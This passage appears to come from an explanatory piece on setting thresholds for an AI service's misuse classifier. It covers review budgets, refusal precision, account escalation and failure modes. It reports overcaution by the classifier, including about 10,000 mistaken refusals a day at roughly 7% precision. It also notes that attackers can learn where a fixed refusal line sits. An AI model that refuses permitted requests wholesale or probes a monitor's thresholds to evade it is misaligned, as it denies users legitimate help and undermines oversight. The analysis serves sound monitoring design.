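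Engineers choose the threshold using a sample of a million interactions drawn from a full week of traffic. About 110 of them should score above the threshold, and reviewers can read those in under six hours and remove the real misuse. Engineers then set the threshold slightly higher than the value estimated from the sample, to allow for sampling error.

The 12 reviewers can read 1,000 items a day. The company reserves 800 places for the highest scores and sets a second fixed line at the score that about 800 interactions a day exceeded last quarter. In the model, about 515 of these 800 are misuse and 285 are false alarms. Another 100 places go to randomly chosen refusals, so that in a week the company can estimate the precision of its refusals (about 7%) to within two percentage points. The last 100 go to interactions very close to the refusal line. Over a quarter, reviewers should find about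 63 cases of misuse among 9,000 such interactions, enough to check the 0.7% misuse rate near the line and therefore the cost ratio.

If an account has refusals in three separate sessions in a calendar month, a reviewer reads its history before deciding whether to suspend it. With 10 million accounts that each have one session of 10 interactions a day, and independent false alarms, about 40 innocent accounts a month reach a reviewer. Busier accounts need a higher count. Police reports have no score threshold, and announcements of campaigns have their own lifetime budget.

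If refusals run at twice the expected number for a week, engineers recalibrate early, and the service keeps refusing flagged requests in the meantime. Under a strict budget rule, alarms could stop when operators most need to understand what has changed.

This design doesn't limit the false discovery rate over the life of the deployment, and that limit matters most for a classifier that screens for a very rare harm. The figure of 40 innocent accounts also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The crime novelist from the section on dependence would reach three refusals in most months, and would be investigated afresh each time unless the reviewer remembered the last review or the account had a note on it.

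The thresholds also don't adjust to changes in misuse within a quarter. If a campaign raised misuse tenfold mid-quarter, about 5,400 interactions a day would cross the review line, and the team can review only 800. If the team read the highest scores first, nearly all of its alarms would still be correct, but most of the campaign would go unread until the team hired more reviewers or grouped the cases. A fixed refusal line also gives attackers up to three months to learn where it is.

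The weakest part may be the figure of 10,000 mistaken refusals a day. Statistics can convert it into a threshold and a relative weight for mistaken refusals and missed misuse, but can't justify it. The managers who choose the figure will hear much more from the customers they refuse than from the victims of misuse they miss.
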